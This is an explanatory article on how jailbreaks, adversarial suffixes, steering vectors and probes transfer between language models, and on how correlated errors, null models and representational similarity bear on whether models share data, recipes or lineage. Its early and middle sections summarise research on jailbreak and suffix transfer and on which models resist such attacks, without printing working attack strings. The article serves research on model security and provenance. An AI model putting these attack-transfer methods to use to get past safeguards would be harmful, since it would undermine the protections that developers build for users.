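# What the transfer of attacks, probes and prompts between AI models reveals about how the models were trained

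## What transfer is and why its cause is hard to identify

A prompt, attack or measuring tool transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was developed for. For example, wording that gets one company's chatbot to solve a puzzle it usually fails may also work on a rival's chatbot. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse, can transfer too, as can some tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out why security researchers study transfer: an attacker who relies on it doesn't need to know the target's design, parameters or training data. Transfer is also evidence about how models were trained. If an odd input has the same effect on two models, their training may have had something in common, and one developer may even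 have copied from the other. How well the match supports either explanation depends on what else could have produced it, and there are many other possible causes.

Researchers found transfer in image classifiers before they found it in chatbots. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a category such as "dog" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that a person would not notice, but the classifier gave wrong answers. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Examples built against one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the largely linear way these networks respond to their inputs. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017),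 reported that transfer is easiest between networks of the same design trained on different data, harder between different designs, and hardest between networks built for different tasks. It also reported a counter-example from Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who argued that transfer might not be an inherent property of deep networks.

### Strategies, models and rates

An elicitation strategy is any input or intervention meant to bring out a behaviour or ability that a model does not show by default. Many of these strategies are ordinary. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, includes prompts that encourage a model to split up a task, access to a Python interpreter, and generating several answers to keep the best. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports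 that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, also called weights) recovered up to half of the performance gap between a raw model and a fully fine-tuned one. When such a small change is enough, the model probably already had the ability, and a strategy that transfers may show only that both models had it.

The main kinds differ in where they act. The examples are invented and harmless.

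| Kind | What the experimenter changes or reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the request | Asking for a list of steps before the answer to a word problem |
| Adversarial suffix | A machine-optimised string, usually meaningless to people, added to the prompt | A string after a question about the weather that makes the model answer in French |
| Soft prompt | Learned lists of numbers fed in ahead of the text, where word encodings would go | A prefix that makes every reply rhyme |
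| Steering vector | The model's activations, midway through its computation | A push towards formal language |
| Probe | Nothing: it only reads the activations | Detecting whether the model encodes "Paris is in France" as true |

Activations are the numbers a network computes from an input, layer after layer, and the list at a given layer is the model's representation of that input there. A steering vector is a direction added to those numbers to change behaviour. One way of finding such a direction appears in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025): run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. For formality, with $A$ a set of formal requests, $B$ a set of casual ones and $h(x)$ the activations for prompt $x$, that gives

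$$v = \text{mean}_{x \in A}\, h(x) - \text{mean}_{x \in B}\, h(x), \qquad h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as truth or falsehood, from the activations. Strictly speaking it elicits nothing, but whether it still works on a second model raises the same puzzle about causes.

Transfer depends heavily on whether a strategy acts on the input or on the activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that networks trained on similar data for similar goals end up mapping inputs to similar outputs even when their representations differ geometrically. Text has much the same meaning in two such networks, but a list of 4,000 activation values has no fixed meaning outside the network that produced it.

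The model on which someone develops a strategy is the source model, and the model on which they then try it is the target model. The transfer rate is the share of strategies successful on the source model that also succeed on the target model:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{strategies that succeed on both models}}{\text{strategies that succeed on the source model}}.$$

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a team tries 100 strategies. Forty succeed on the source model, and 24 of those also succeed on the target, a transfer rate of 60%. But 58 of the 100 succeed on the target overall, so knowing that a strategy worked on the source tells the team almost nothing about whether it will work on the target. The rate also depends on the direction of transfer, since from target to source it is 24 out of 58, or 41%.

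Studies also define success differently. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sample ten responses to each prompt and have another model score each from 0 to 1. They call the average score the prompt's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt with nine responses scored 0 and one scored 0.8 therefore has a strength of 0.08 and a success of 0.8. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, generate a single response to each prompt by choosing the most probable token at each step, then measure how much adding the suffix raises the rate at which the model complies. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

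### Where two models can come to share something

Some of the overlap comes from design choices made before training. Most current language models share a broad architecture, the transformer, in which each layer updates the representation of every piece of text using the pieces before it. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into those pieces (tokens), vary more. Meade and colleagues could not optimise one suffix jointly on Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma because the models' tokenizers differ.

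Pretraining follows, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. These came from web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the reasoning model it built on V3. Other developers crawl the same web, so two developers can share much of their pretraining data without exchanging files.

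After pretraining, a post-training recipe turns the text predictor into an assistant. The usual recipe is to fine-tune the model on example answers and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. Recipes spread when developers publish them. DeepSeek described fine-tuning its R1 model on a few thousand worked examples of reasoning, then running reinforcement learning at scale, with rewards partly for final answers that matched the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls that pipeline the de facto reference implementation for training of this kind. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) suggested that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models. Developers who followed DeepSeek's recipe may have nothing else in common.

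Some models are more closely related because one descends from another. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Vicuna and Koala, two open models in Meade's study, learned from larger assistants this way. A developer can also start from existing weights, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 from V3's base version. Lineage means descent through either copied weights or distillation.

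Two models count as independently trained if each began from its own random weights and neither developer used the other model's weights or outputs. Their public training data may still overlap. Some models are hard to classify under this definition. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pretraining, but that some of the web pages it crawled contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have picked up knowledge indirectly. According to Scientific American, the company also told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Even if both statements are accurate, V3 is neither fully independent of OpenAI's models nor a student of them in the ordinary sense.

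### Five explanations

**Shared data** is the oldest explanation for transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that pictures contain patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see. A feature $f$ assigns a number to each picture $x$. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$ is positive, and non-robust if small permitted changes to the picture can destroy or reverse that correlation. Any network trained for accuracy will learn such features because they help it predict the label. An adversarial example flips these features, so it also fools any other network that relies on them.

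In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a wrong label for it by a fixed rule, and altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. They stored the altered picture under the wrong label, so to a person the whole collection looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 43.7% of unaltered test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, where guessing would give 10% and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the categories. The team then trained five architectures on a collection of this kind, built using one source network. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often the source network's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. Five architectures is a small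 sample, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial vulnerability may have other causes too.

"Shared data" in this argument means data of the same kind, not necessarily the same files. Szegedy's networks were trained on different pictures and were still vulnerable to the same adversarial examples, so this kind of transfer isn't evidence that anyone took someone else's dataset.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to draw a harmful response under the general distribution of text, and model-specific if it exploits a peculiarity of one network. Data-specific prompts should transfer because different models train on much of the same text, while model-specific prompts generally should not. They developed attacks on Llama3-8B and tried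 them on five targets. As this explanation predicts, natural-sounding prompts sampled from a text-generating model transferred considerably better than optimised strings. But two of the five targets were hardened versions of Llama3-8B, and the experiment did not vary how much data the models shared. If shared data is the cause, transfer should increase with the overlap in training text, regardless of who made the models, and should be weaker between models trained on less of the same text, such as those trained mostly on different languages.

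A **shared recipe** would produce transfer differently, by leaving the same gaps in two models whose developers used the same post-training method. Transfer should then occur between different companies' models wherever the method matches, and fail between models with the same pretraining but different post-training. Evidence from Meade and colleagues partly supports this. Across 13 open models, suffixes developed on Vicuna and Guanaco often worked on other models whose developers had not used preference optimisation for safety (training on comparisons between better and worse answers). They worked poorly on models that had gone through it, with an average effect of zero on three of them. However, the recipe that mattered here was the target's, and a recipe that simply makes a model harder to attack would give the same result even if the models had no gaps in common.

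In the same study, suffixes developed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion one, and the reverse. This is surprising because the two belong to one model family, meaning models that a developer releases under one name, usually with common data, tokenizer and methods. If attacks transfer between any models, they should transfer between these. Part of the explanation is probably that there was little to transfer, because suffixes optimised directly on the 13-billion model raised its rate of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average. A failure to transfer is weak evidence when the attack barely works on the model it was developed on.

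The **lineage** explanation predicts transfer between parent and child models, or between two students of one teacher, and much less elsewhere. It also predicts that models will pass on arbitrary quirks that no text or sensible training method would produce on its own. This explanation has the advantage that researchers can test it by creating the cause and watching for the effect. Angell and colleagues trained source models on a target model's answers to harmless requests only, and jailbreaks that worked on the source then transferred better to the target. This shows that distillation can cause transfer, but the experiment was not designed to measure how much of the transfer between commercial models comes from distillation.

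Models may also **converge independently**, because any sufficiently good model of the same world ends up with similar representations. If so, transfer should increase as models become more capable, even between models whose developers share neither training recipes nor outputs. It should also extend to probes and steering vectors, once someone has worked out how to translate between one model's activations and the other's. In practice, this explanation is hard to tell apart from shared data, because every frontier model has been trained on text about the same world.

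Finally, the **strategy may just be strong**. Asking for intermediate steps helps many models with arithmetic, and no one infers from this that the models are related. If strength alone explains transfer, a strategy that works very reliably on its source should work on nearly every target, and any exceptions should depend on the target's robustness, not its relation to the source. Angell's team found that strength on the source model predicts success elsewhere, but it predicted success better for pairs of models with similar representations, which strength alone would not explain. Strategies for bringing out abilities may also transfer less well than this explanation suggests, since the AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

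Several of these explanations, or all of them, can be true at once, and most pairs of models differ in several respects. Transfer between two sizes of one model family is compatible with nearly all of these explanations. Pairs that differ in only a few respects are more useful, such as two copies of one base model where only one has learned from a teacher model, or two models trained with the same recipe on separate data. Such pairs are scarce unless researchers train them on purpose.

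### How far a transfer result should move a belief

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that one model was distilled from another, $U$ the hypothesis that the two are unrelated, and $E$ the evidence. In its likelihood-ratio form the rule is

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(U \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid U)}.$$

The odds of distillation after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as often the evidence appears in distilled pairs as in unrelated ones. The numbers that follow are invented.

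Suppose the prior probability of distillation is 20%, or odds of 0.25, and a jailbreak transfers between the two models. If such transfer occurs in 80% of distilled pairs and 60% of unrelated pairs, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. This raises the odds to 0.33 and the probability of distillation to 25%. Now suppose the models instead share a marker, such as a peculiar response to a meaningless string, that appears in 50% of distilled pairs and 1% of unrelated pairs. The likelihood ratio is 50, which raises the odds to 12.5 and the probability to about 93%. The marker is much stronger evidence of distillation, even though it is missing in half of distilled pairs, because it rarely appears in unrelated ones.

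The two tests are, however, equally weak at clearing a developer of suspicion. If the jailbreak fails to transfer, the probability drops from 20% to about 11%. A missing marker also lowers it from 20% to about 11%.

Combining weak evidence is risky when the pieces aren't independent. Ten transferring jailbreaks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise the probability to about 82% if they were independent. But ten rewordings of one trick succeed and fail together, so the correct update may be hardly larger than for one of them.

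The result usually depends most on the figure for unrelated pairs, which can change easily. If the teacher's unusual response has been posted so widely online that 20% of unrelated models have learned it from crawled pages, the ratio falls from 50 to 2.5 and the probability falls from 93% to 38%. DeepSeek says its model may have picked up OpenAI's answers from crawled pages in this way.

Outsiders struggle to estimate that rate for commercial models because they often cannot tell which pairs are unrelated. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found companies most opaque about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. On Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, six companies including Google and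 OpenAI score zero for basic information about the model itself. Researchers can measure the rate directly on models whose history they know, mostly open ones and ones they train themselves. Otherwise they need a null model, a statistical account of how much two unrelated models would be expected to agree.

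## Correlated wrong answers and what unrelated models would do

Multiple-choice tests provide most of the evidence on how similarly models from different developers behave. Two good models give the same answer to most questions because each has only one right answer, so researchers look mainly at the mistakes. If two models keep choosing the same one of three wrong options, they probably have something in common, or that option is unusually tempting.

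*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards. The one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, provided the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. Stanford's HELM provided the answers of 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 questions. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, choosing among them at random would produce a match a third of the time, but the average pair of models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random choice would produce a match 12.7% of the time, but the average pair matched 42.3% of the time.

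In the team's regression, agreement on Hugging Face was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. The coefficients imply that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models. So two accurate models from rival companies would typically agree more often than two average models from one company. Independent convergence predicts this. But accurate models also avoid the obvious mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may be the ones with a single tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

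Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, all but about four. For comparison, two of Meta's Llama models, one of them based on a close relative of the other, matched on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Tempting wrong options can't explain the match, because every other pair was given the same questions and the average was 60%. Some direct connection is likely, but its nature can't be determined from the match rate, and a mix-up in the leaderboard's records could also explain the match.

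### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Overall agreement rises with accuracy even between unrelated models. If models 1 and 2 have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and are otherwise independent, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

This gives 50% for two models with 50% accuracy and 82% for two with 90%. Error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised to compare image classifiers with people, takes the agreement observed beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

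$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted it to multiple choice. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, which they are not. The new measure, CAPA, counts only matching options, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just the top choice. With $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ for the probabilities on option $o$, observed agreement is the average over questions of $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$. The chance level becomes

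$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot \text{mean}\!\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\right),$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities on the correct option and $K$ is the number of options. CAPA is 0 when two models agree no more than independent models of their accuracy would.

The team sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. On both benchmarks, CAPA rose with accuracy. It rose more steeply among instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) than among raw text predictors, which Goel and colleagues attribute to developers using similar instruction datasets. A comparison in their appendix fits that explanation. Falcon3, a family from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, includes a transformer and a model built on a different architecture,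 Mamba. Before instruction tuning, these two models were more similar to each other (0.06) than to Llama or Mistral models of similar accuracy (0.01 to 0.04). Among the instruction-tuned versions, the Falcon3 transformer was more similar to Llama (0.17) and Mistral (0.16) than to the Falcon3 Mamba model (0.11). A shared post-training recipe would produce this pattern, though the comparison covers only a handful of models.

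### Forecasts and estimates

Similar correlations appear outside multiple choice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different developers, for probabilities on 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude.

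Some of the answers may have been in the training data, since the questions resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro therefore removed the 154 questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. On the remaining 414, the average correlation was 0.78, about the same as the 0.77 on the full set. The filter is crude because it misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen and removes some that were merely easy. Still, leaks common to all three models don't seem to explain the result.

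A more serious problem is that subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlate by itself. Suppose that two forecasters know nothing and give random probabilities scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions of which half resolve yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast adds 0.04 of its own, so their errors correlate at

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86.$$

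That is higher than the correlation for any of the three pairs of models, even though these forecasters have nothing in common. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not these 568 questions. Without a baseline computed on the same questions, a correlation of 0.77 is very hard to interpret. The study also can't separate the causes Spiro suggests, which are overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and shared architecture.

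Estimation questions with numerical answers avoid part of this problem, because errors can differ in size as well as direction. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 such questions, repeating each question about 350 times per model. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged them for each model and question. Across pairs of models, these averages correlated at 0.83, or at 0.64 to 0.67 when they limited the influence of extreme quantities. Pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs, whereas on Kim's leaderboards they were. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that the correlations don't identify a cause, because similar training text, peculiarities of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce them. They checked the key and concluded that its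 mistakes were not the main source.

### Adding difficulty to the null model

Kim's and Goel's teams adjusted their chance levels for accuracy or the number of options, but treated all questions as equally hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that much of the apparent excess agreement comes from that assumption. They use "monoculture" to mean models agreeing more than independent models would. Garg also co-authored Kim's paper.

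A hypothetical test shows how large the effect can be. Half its questions are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, and on any given question, one model's success is independent of the other's.

| | Each model right | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
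| Hard questions | 10% | 1% | 81% | 82% |
| Whole test | 50% | 41% | 41% | 82% |
| Simple null for the whole test | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Both models are 50% accurate, so the simple null, $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, predicts 50% agreement, but they agree 82% of the time. Error consistency is therefore $(0.82-0.50)/(1-0.50) = 0.64$, which looks like strong evidence of a connection even though the models are unrelated.

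To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its one-dimensional form, the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The cumulative normal function $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. In the example, both models have $\theta = 0$, and $d$ is $1.28$ for easy questions and $-1.28$ for hard ones, which reproduces the 90% and 10%.

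After fitting the model, the team subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlates these residuals between models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty can account for. In the example, the correlation is zero, as it should be.

The team tried four baselines on HELM, with 72 models, and on the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 451. Three ignored differences in question difficulty: Kim's, Goel's and an item response model that held difficulty constant. The fourth let difficulty vary, which substantially reduced the excess correlation on both datasets. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

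The main analysis treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing a correct option or avoiding a wrong one. A wrong option that most models choose is therefore a difficult item. Such options matter for Kim's measure, which uses only questions both models got wrong and assumes that they pick evenly among the wrong options. Suppose instead that unrelated models that fail a question choose one wrong option 75% of the time, another 15% and the last 10%. They will then choose the same wrong option on $0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2$, or about 60%, of the questions they both fail, the same as the HELM average.

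Wrong options differ a lot in their appeal. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question on Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was attractive. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model of each option's appeal to the answers of 189 language models. It predicted held-out answers better than statistical models that used only whether each answer was right or wrong.

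Goel's team had judged that difficulty was not a significant confounder. They grouped questions by how many models got them right and found that average CAPA was similar in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. That makes it less likely that hard questions alone explain why accurate models resemble each other. However, the check did not adjust the chance level for difficulty, which is where Jo's team found the large effect.

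The smaller correlations don't prove that the models are independent, because shared training data can itself make questions difficult. A question may be hard for every model because the web pages they all learned from repeat the same error. An item response model treats this as difficulty and removes its effect on the correlation. The correction therefore suits claims about one pair of models, such as that one learned from the other's outputs, because testing them requires setting aside whatever affects all models. It is much less suitable for testing whether language models in general share blind spots.

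### A null model that explains any agreement

If accounting for question difficulty in the null model removes much of the excess agreement, accounting for more factors could remove the rest. For example, the null model might also allow some models to be better at mathematics and others at law. Jo and colleagues prove that there is no natural point at which to stop adding factors, because for any pattern of agreement among any number of models, there is a null model under which they are all independent.

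To prove this for two models, we can sort the questions into four types: those both get right, those only the first gets right, those only the second gets right, and those both get wrong. Within a type, each model is either always right or always wrong, so knowing how one did adds no information about the other. The models are therefore independent given the type, even if they are exact copies. For $m$ models, the same method needs at most $2^m$ types.

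Nobody would seriously propose such a null, but realistic ones get closer to it as they gain parameters. A second theorem states that if a series of increasingly rich nulls can approximate the data arbitrarily closely, the average leftover covariance between any two models shrinks to zero. When the team gave each model several abilities instead of one, the leftover correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero as the number of abilities rose to 64.

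Choosing the null that fits best is therefore a poor rule, since the richest null always fits best and leaves no excess correlation to detect. Researchers have to decide on other grounds which shared causes count as background. Jo and colleagues recommend using theory to justify a small set of reasonable nulls and reporting the results under each. If the question is whether two developers share data, a null that allows for mathematical skill is easy to defend. A null that allows for a separate ability for each developer's models would treat the correlation the researcher is looking for as background.

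### When the comparison models are too alike

A second problem is that difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so the measured correlation depends on which models are in the study. If a study contains only ten copies of one model, all ten get each question right or all ten get it wrong. The fitted difficulties are extreme, the predictions are perfect and the residuals are zero, so the copies show no excess correlation. If the study also includes 90 unrelated models that are each right on a random half of the questions, difficulty is estimated from all 100 models. The success rate is then about 55% on questions the copies get right and about 45% on questions they get wrong. The copies all do better than predicted on the first group and worse on the second, so their residuals correlate almost perfectly, even though their answers haven't changed.

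Jo and colleagues found the same effect with real models. They trained 40 random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The forests should make similar mistakes, but they appeared uncorrelated when the analysis included only forests. The correlation appeared as the team added 2 logistic regressions, 15 small neural networks and finally 25 artificial models that succeeded at random. On the HELM benchmark, OpenAI's models also looked unrelated to one another until the analysis included models from other companies.

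A further theorem explains why. Let $h$ measure how much the models and questions vary in the direction where they vary least. Estimates of ability and difficulty that fit the data to within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best fit can differ from the best-fitting estimates by up to $C\varepsilon/\sqrt{h}$ for some constant $C$ (ignoring changes of scale that leave every prediction the same). When $h$ is close to zero, this bound is very loose, and the data give little indication of whether a question is hard or the models are alike.

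Jo's team therefore says it cannot tell whether the HELM models are independent once difficulty is taken into account or so similar that the method can't detect it. The more varied Hugging Face models gave a clearer answer. When the team gave each model two abilities, the models formed two clusters that did not follow overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The clusters lined up better with who had made the models and how, so the team concludes that some real excess agreement remains among the Hugging Face models.

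### What a study of transfer has to state

The same arithmetic applies when the items are attacks or prompts instead of questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If they err at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both err together at a rate of

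$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In one set of tests, 15 open models judged whether claims were true. With one kind of probe on the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. That share depended as much on how often each model erred as on whether their errors were related.

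Reading $p_S$ and $p_T$ as the success rates of a set of strategies on the source and target models, and dividing by $p_S$, gives the transfer rate:

$$\text{transfer rate} = p_T + \rho\sqrt{p_T(1-p_T)\,\frac{1-p_S}{p_S}}.$$

The hypothetical team's 60% transfer rate in the previous section implies a correlation of only 0.03. But even a high correlation would not show that the models are related, because attacks vary in strength just as questions vary in difficulty. If the easy and hard questions in the table were strong and weak attacks, 82% of the attacks that worked on the source would also work on the target, compared with 50% of all attacks, even though the models are unrelated.

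A study that infers a common origin from transfer therefore has to state its null model and whether that null allows for the strength of each strategy. For example, in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 500 test questions to 24 models from ten families, fitted null models with a single skill, and simulated data from each null to see how much structure would appear by chance. The largest excess over chance came from a preference for particular answer letters, mostly due to one small Llama model that replied "A" 81% of the time.

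Reordering the answer options and counting a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order removed most of that effect. The remaining effect was marginal, and later analysis attributed it mainly to two pairs of near-duplicates, successive versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These had the two highest remaining correlations of the 276 possible pairs. Ali did not test why they fail together, and he chose some of the analyses after seeing the data. Even so, comparison with a simple null identified the two pairs that anyone who knew the models' history would have expected.

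Ali could find them because most of the other models were not closely related. A study of whether one chatbot learned from another needs a similar comparison group, with models from several developers, some trained on different data or by different methods, and preferably some pairs whose history is known.

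## Whether separately trained models come to represent the world alike

When developers publish their models' weights, researchers can compare the models' activations as well as their outputs, and they often find the activations more alike than the models' separate histories would suggest. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens because neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, on different data, and on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside it. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and better models recover more of the reality that produces them.

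If separately trained models do come to represent the world alike, probes and prompts would often transfer even between unrelated models, so transfer would be weaker evidence that one model was copied from another or that both were trained with the same recipe.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

The seventeenth activation in one model has no counterpart in another, so measures of representational similarity compare relations between inputs instead. They ask whether two models place the same inputs in similar relations to one another. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of $n$ inputs, this measure finds the $k$ other inputs with the closest representations in model A, does the same in model B, and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

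$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k = 2$, and prompts 2 and 3 are nearest to prompt 1 in model A, while prompts 2 and 4 are nearest in model B. The lists share one neighbour out of two, so prompt 1 scores 1/2. Some researchers instead divide by the number of different prompts across both lists, a measure called intersection over union. Here there are three (2, 3 and 4), so the score is 1/3. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator. If the overlap is divided by $k$, two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

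Huh and colleagues applied the measure to 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training pictures. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. The team then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and compared the resulting neighbourhoods. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of the vision models, even though most of these vision models had never processed text and the language models had never processed pictures. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

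Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why separately trained models might come to represent the world alike. First, training on more tasks imposes more constraints, which fewer representations can satisfy. Second, large models have the capacity to come close to the best possible representation, whereas small ones may reach different approximations of it. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data. They argue that this tendency grows stronger with size and keeps a large network from developing a needlessly complex representation of its own.

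They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. It concerns a model that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best such model gives observations $a$ and $b$ a similarity of

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant, which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the probabilities are the same for both, so a picture model and a text model end up with the same similarities. Real observations don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues give their own counterexamples: words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

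These three causes also don't establish the conclusion, because each pushes a model towards the best account of its training data. If two developers crawl the same web pages, their models will be pushed towards similar representations even if the pages describe the world inaccurately.

### How size inflates the scores

Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses how similar every pair of inputs is, instead of only which inputs are nearest. Let $X$ be a table of model A's activations, with one row for each input and one column for each activation, and let $Y$ be the same for model B. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

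$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each model had only one activation, it would be the squared correlation between the two. For example, three prompts with activations of −1, 0 and 1 in one model and 2, 0 and −2 in the other give $(-4)^2/(2\times 8) = 1$, because CKA ignores changes of scale and direction.

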